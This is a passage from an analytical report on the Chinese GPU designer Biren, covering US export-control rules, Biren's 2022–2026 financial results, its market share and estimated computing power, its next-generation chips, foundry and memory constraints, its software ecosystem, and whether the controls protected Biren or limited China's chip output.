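A company on the Entity List can try to get chips through an intermediary. The foundry sees a layout and a customer's name, and may not know who is behind the order. BIS has tried to prevent this with two further rules.

The first, the foundry due diligence rule of January 2025, makes foundries and packaging companies presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip. They can overcome that presumption if BIS trusts the designer or, in some cases, if a trusted company confirms that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The BR100, with 77 billion, would have failed that test. Biren already could not lawfully order from a foreign foundry by then, so the rule matters mainly for an unlisted company that might order on its behalf.

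BIS tightened the rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which mainly restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. Foundries and packagers now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the headquarters of the designer's ultimate parent can count as well as the designer's own location. A Chinese group therefore can't avoid the change just by putting its design company in another country. The law firm also notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

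Until September 2025, the Entity List applied only to the companies it named, so a legally separate subsidiary could buy controlled goods for its own use. Under the new Affiliates Rule, as BIS (2025) summarised it, the same restrictions automatically apply to any company in which one or more listed companies hold a combined stake of at least 50%, directly or indirectly.

Four unlisted Biren companies would come under this rule. Biren says they neither buy nor plan to buy anything subject to the EAR, so it expects no material effect. If that is accurate, the rule would remove the option of buying such items through these companies, which Biren isn't using.

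The rule has barely been in force. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after trade talks between the United States and China. Shortly before the suspension ended, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027. China likewise extended the suspension of its own export restrictions on 16 American companies and organisations, and Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) linked that decision to the eighth round of trade talks. Whether Biren's unlisted subsidiaries come under the Entity List in January may therefore depend more on those talks than on anything Biren does.

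## How much does Biren add to China's AI computing, and what does that say about export controls?

Biren sold very little until the second half of 2025, almost three years after TSMC reportedly stopped making its chips. The figures below come from Biren's annual report and its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). I calculated the figures for the second half of 2025 by subtracting the first half from the full year.

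| Period | Revenue (RMB million) | Gross margin | Reported loss (RMB million) | Adjusted loss (RMB million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.5 | 100% | 1,474 | 1,038 |
| 2023 | 62.0 | 76% | 1,744 | 1,051 |
| 2024 | 336.8 | 53% | 1,538 | 767 |
| 2025 | 1,034.6 | 54% | 16,493 | 874 |
| First half of 2025 | 58.9 | 32% | 1,601 | 552 |
| Second half of 2025 | 975.7 | 55% | 14,893 | 322 |
| First half of 2026 | 1,235.5 | 43% | 377 | 337 |

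In dollars, Biren's revenue was about $154 million in 2025 and $183.9 million in the first half of 2026.

Biren's reported loss for 2025 is mostly an accounting effect. Its early investors had the right to sell their shares back to the company, and Biren had to count the value of that right as a debt. The debt grew as Biren's valuation rose, which added RMB 15.5 billion to the loss without using any cash. The right ended when Biren listed. The adjusted loss excludes this charge, along with share-based pay and listing costs.

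### How fast is Biren growing?

Biren's revenue rose nearly 2,000% year on year in the first half of 2026, but it had sold almost nothing a year earlier. Compared with the second half of 2025, revenue rose 27% while gross margin fell from 55% to 43%, so gross profit fell slightly. Blackwood (2026), in *Biren revenue surges nearly 2,000%*, also notes the small base but treats the rising gross margin as a sign that the growth is sound, though the margin rose only in comparison with the weak first half of 2025.

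Biren had warned investors about the comparison. According to *壁仞科技：上半年营收暴涨2107%* (杨, 2026), the company said it had delivered most of its high-end products in the second half of 2025. It also credited demand from AI coding tools, AI agents and generative AI. Supply probably mattered as much as demand, because the BR166 entered mass production only in August 2025.

Biren had not yet collected much of the new revenue. Customers owed it RMB 1.12 billion at the end of June 2026, and by 28 August they had paid 23% of that. Biren normally gives customers 30 to 180 days to pay, so this is not alarming yet.

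### Who buys the chips?

Biren's early customers were mainly state-backed computing centres, telecom operators and AI data centres. In a note on a visit to the company, Kevin Zhang and Aaron Guo of the broker CMB International (2026) put the five largest customers at 71% of revenue in 2025. The largest accounted for about 19%, down from 54.5% in 2024. Most of the 2024 figure probably came from one contract, for a 1,024-GPU cluster in Nanjing priced at RMB 180 million. Biren's total revenue that year was RMB 337 million.

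Internet companies are a harder market because they buy in large quantities and have engineers who can compare chips closely. In June 2026, Huxiu's *壁仞科技港股上市首日飙涨82%，国产GPU赛道价值重估*, an analysis by Dolphin Research, found that Biren was selling the BR166 only to state-backed AI projects and had no large orders from internet companies. In August, Biren said it had passed the supplier checks of major internet customers and begun volume deliveries, but it did not name the customers or say how much they had bought.

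### What share of the Chinese market does Biren have?

Biren's revenue of $154 million is about 0.3% of the Chinese AI chip market, which one forecast put at $50.4 billion in 2025. The market research firm TrendForce gave only an upper limit for Biren's share, "below 3%", according to Tom's Hardware's *China's AI accelerator supplier Biren posts 2,000% year-over-year revenue growth*.

Biren is also smaller than its closest rival, Moore Threads, which BIS put on the Entity List the same day as Biren. Moore Threads had revenue of RMB 1.74 billion in the first half of 2026 (Chi, 2026, *China’s ‘Nvidia alternative’ Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue*), 40% more than Biren. Its gross margin was also higher, at 57%.

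### How much computing power is that?

Biren has not published unit sales for the period since June 2025, so any estimate depends on a guess about prices. Two earlier prices give a very wide range:

- The Nanjing cluster cost about RMB 176,000 per GPU, a price that includes the servers around the chips.
- Biren sold 12,150 BR106 chips between the start of 2023 and June 2025, when its total revenue was RMB 458 million. That is at most RMB 38,000 per chip on average.

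At those prices, Biren's 2025 sales would amount to 6,000 to 27,000 BR106 chips, counting each two-die BR166 as two. If the BR106 has the same peak speed as the BR104, as its other specifications suggest, these chips would have the combined peak speed of about 3,000 to 14,000 Nvidia H100s. In practice they might match fewer H100s, since the BR104 ran at a third of the H100's speed on one of its two MLPerf tests. For comparison, xAI's first Colossus data centre opened in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s.

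Zhang and Guo also cite figures from the research firm IDC, as reported by Reuters. IDC counted about 4 million AI accelerator cards sold in China in 2025, including about 2.2 million from Nvidia and 1.65 million from Chinese companies. By the estimate above, Biren's share of the total was between 0.15% and 0.7%, and Nvidia sold at least 80 cards in China for every BR106 equivalent that Biren sold.

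Nvidia's share of all the cards in IDC's count was about 55%, which also casts doubt on Blackwood's figure of 97.6% for its share of the Chinese GPU market. The higher figure may be older, or may exclude AI chips that are not GPUs, such as Huawei's.

Huawei is by far the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, but the IDC totals that Zhang and Guo give do not separate it from the others. The totals also count cards rather than computing power, so a slow card for running small models counts as much as a flagship. They therefore can't be used to compare Biren's computing power directly with Huawei's, although Biren accounts for at most about 2% of the Chinese-made cards.

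### The next chips

Biren's current chips all use its 2022 architecture, and Huxiu judges that competitors have overtaken the BR166 in memory, links and number formats. The BR166 lacks built-in support for FP8 and FP4, which store each number in 8 or 4 bits so that a chip can handle more numbers at once. Its successor, the BR20X, supports both formats and has more memory and faster links. Huxiu compares the BR20X with Nvidia's H200, which came out in 2024.

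| Product | What Biren has shown or delivered | What it has only announced |
|---|---|---|
| BR20X | First chips that switch on and pass start-up tests (October 2026) | Customer samples and mass production |
| BR30X (data centres) and BR31X (smaller devices) | Nothing yet; early research and feasibility studies | Launch in 2028 |
| LightSphere X, an optically linked system built from current chips | A 2,048-card cluster at a national computing centre | Use of the technology with later chips |
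| 1,024-GPU optically linked system | The design, presented in July 2026 | A working system of that size |

The BR20X is running slightly late. In March 2026 Biren still planned to launch it commercially that year, but in October it told investors to expect samples and mass production "within the next several quarters", according to Eastmoney's *壁仞科技新一代产品BR20X成功点亮 客户送样及商业化量产在即* (2026). The first chip has powered on, which is a milestone because serious design errors often show up at that point. This doesn't show how many working dies the foundry will get from each wafer.

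The 1,024-GPU system is an attempt to make up for slower chips by linking more of them. In an ordinary cluster, the eight GPUs inside a server exchange data much faster than GPUs in different servers do. Biren's Nanjing cluster, which has 128 servers, works this way. A "supernode" or "SuperPod" extends the fast links to a much larger group of GPUs, so they can read one another's memory almost as if they were in one server. This helps most with models too large for eight chips.

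Copper wires lose too much signal over distance to connect a very large group of GPUs. Ding Yunfan, a Biren vice-president, said copper limits current designs to 128 GPUs (Cao, 2026, *Chinese chip start-up Biren bets on light-based ‘supernodes’ to match Nvidia*). Biren's design uses near-packaged optics, which puts the parts that turn electrical signals into light beside the processor. Biren says this allows up to 1,024 GPUs in one group. But the system needs Biren's next-generation chips, and Biren first reported working ones in October, so it almost certainly had no complete system running when it presented the design in July.

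The existing LightSphere X system is better evidence that Biren can make optical links work. It connects current chips, and Biren says it trains typical mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token) more than 30% faster. Biren did not publish the test conditions or say exactly what it compared the system with.

### Foundry capacity and memory

Biren's sales, like those of every Chinese AI chip designer, depend on how many chips it can get made. Huxiu estimates demand for AI chips in 2026 at 4.2 million and supply at 2.6 million, and expects the gap to last until 2028 or 2029. During a shortage like this, a company that can deliver chips in volume can sell them even if they are not very good.

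According to Huxiu, only two Chinese foundries, SMIC and Hua Hong, can supply the advanced capacity, and officials ration it by strategic priority rather than by price. That favours Biren, which is backed by the Shanghai government and has Hua Hong as a shareholder. Biren has reportedly prepared to use Hua Hong as well as its present foundry. But Hua Hong is still starting up its 7 nm line, and it has to print the finest patterns in several passes with older lithography machines. Each extra pass raises the cost and the risk of defects.

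Rationing also means Biren adds less to China's computing power than its sales suggest. If Biren gets a wafer that would otherwise have gone to Huawei, the national total changes only by the difference in the computing power the two companies can get from it. Biren's contribution would be larger if Hua Hong's new line supplied it with wafers that no other designer could have used.

High-bandwidth memory is a separate limit, because a foundry can't make up for a shortage of it and US controls restrict the foreign supply. Biren says it has secured ample capacity across its supply chain, but to do so it raised its prepayments for goods and services from RMB 465 million to RMB 1,534 million in the first half of 2026. In October, with component prices rising and capacity tight, it announced the sale of another HK$4.04 billion in shares, mainly to buy supplies and prepare for production of the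 BR20X.

### BIRENSUPA against CUDA

Nvidia's other advantage is CUDA, the software platform it has developed since the mid-2000s. Most AI developers use CUDA indirectly. They describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which breaks the model into standard operations and runs each one using a small program called a kernel. On an Nvidia chip, CUDA's libraries supply well-tuned kernels for nearly all of these operations. Biren has to write its own kernels for its platform, BIRENSUPA, and a slow kernel can leave much of a chip's computing power unused.

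A developer may therefore be able to move a model built from common operations to Biren's chips with little work. But if the developer has written custom CUDA kernels to make the model faster, someone has to rewrite those kernels and tune them for Biren's chips.

Biren says its BIRENSUPA software runs more than a thousand models without changes and supported dozens of new ones, including DeepSeek-V4, on the day they came out. But getting a model to run is much easier than getting it to run efficiently. Biren also says customers have trained models on clusters of a thousand of its cards, with the same accuracy as on "industry incumbent products" and at higher speed, but it does not name those products. Huxiu describes the software as not very open and prone to problems in complex uses.

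Biren now focuses on supporting common open-source frameworks. This makes it easier for customers to leave Nvidia, but as Huxiu points out, it gives them no particular reason to stay with Biren. A customer whose model runs through PyTorch on a Biren chip can try a Moore Threads chip next. SUPACODE, Biren's AI agent platform for adapting software, may further reduce the work of moving to its chips, though rivals can build similar tools.

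Biren planned to spend HK$2.48 billion, 40% of the money from its listing, on software. By the end of June 2026 it had spent HK$157 million of that, and HK$1.30 billion of the HK$2.79 billion it set aside for hardware.

### Did the controls give Biren a protected market?

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure, arguing that they had motivated Chinese chipmakers and brought them government support. Tom's Hardware similarly argues that Biren's sales rose because the controls had stopped Nvidia and other American companies from supplying China.

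The argument that export controls protect Biren from Nvidia fits the dates only from 2025 onwards. In 2023 and 2024, Nvidia could still sell China chips that it had slowed down to comply with the rules, first the A800 and H800 and then the H20. The controls therefore gave Biren little protection in those years, although they had already cut it off from its foundry. Its revenue for the two years combined was less than RMB 400 million.

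In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, which in effect stopped its sale. Huxiu says this turned Chinese GPUs from an option into a necessity. Biren's revenue rose more than sixteenfold between the first and second halves of that year, but at least two other things changed: Biren started mass production of the BR166, and the Chinese government began to discourage purchases from Nvidia.

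American export controls can't be the only reason Chinese customers turned to domestic chips in late 2025, because Beijing was also turning Nvidia away. Washington agreed in July 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H20 again. China's internet regulator then summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks, and in September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200. Turning Nvidia away was Beijing's own choice, though it might have been less willing to do so if earlier controls had not convinced it that American supply was unreliable.

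Nvidia could still sell in China, and if IDC's count is right, it sold more cards there in 2025 than all Chinese companies combined.

Huang's point about government support is partly right in Biren's case. Huxiu traces the investment boom that produced Biren to 2019, when the US government put Huawei on the Entity List and Chinese investors began looking for domestic replacements. Shanghai and Guangzhou later helped keep Biren in business, and government grants were the main reason its "other income" nearly tripled to RMB 290 million in 2025. But most of its new money in 2026 came from the stock market. Biren raised about HK$6.2 billion in its listing and HK$7.0 billion in July, after costs, before it announced the October sale.

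### Did they hold down China's output?

Defenders of the controls judge them by how many advanced chips China can make. Jeffrey Kessler, as head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That estimate seems too low next to IDC's figure of 1.65 million Chinese cards, but IDC included every Chinese maker and many weaker chips, and some of the cards may have contained dies made abroad in earlier years.

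The case that export controls have reduced chip output is stronger than Kessler's number alone suggests. In 2022 Biren was about to start volume production at TSMC, which could have made as many chips as Biren could pay for. Biren now has to compete for rationed capacity at foundries that can't buy the best lithography machines. Those foundries would be short of capacity even if BIS had never listed Biren, because separate controls restrict the machines. The chip controls and the Entity List add to the shortage by keeping Biren and other Chinese designers from having their chips made in Taiwan.

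With access to TSMC, Biren would have had better chips, and its customers would still have had few alternatives as long as the US restricted Nvidia's exports. If Nvidia had been free to sell the H100 in China, many of those customers would probably have bought it instead. Biren may therefore have gained customers from the same controls that left China with fewer chips overall.

Even Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and Biren's installations are small by American standards. Biren's largest disclosed cluster has 2,048 cards. Its peak speed is roughly that of 1,000 H100s if each card holds one BR106, or 2,000 if each holds a BR166. xAI's Colossus had 50 to 100 times that peak speed when it opened in 2024.
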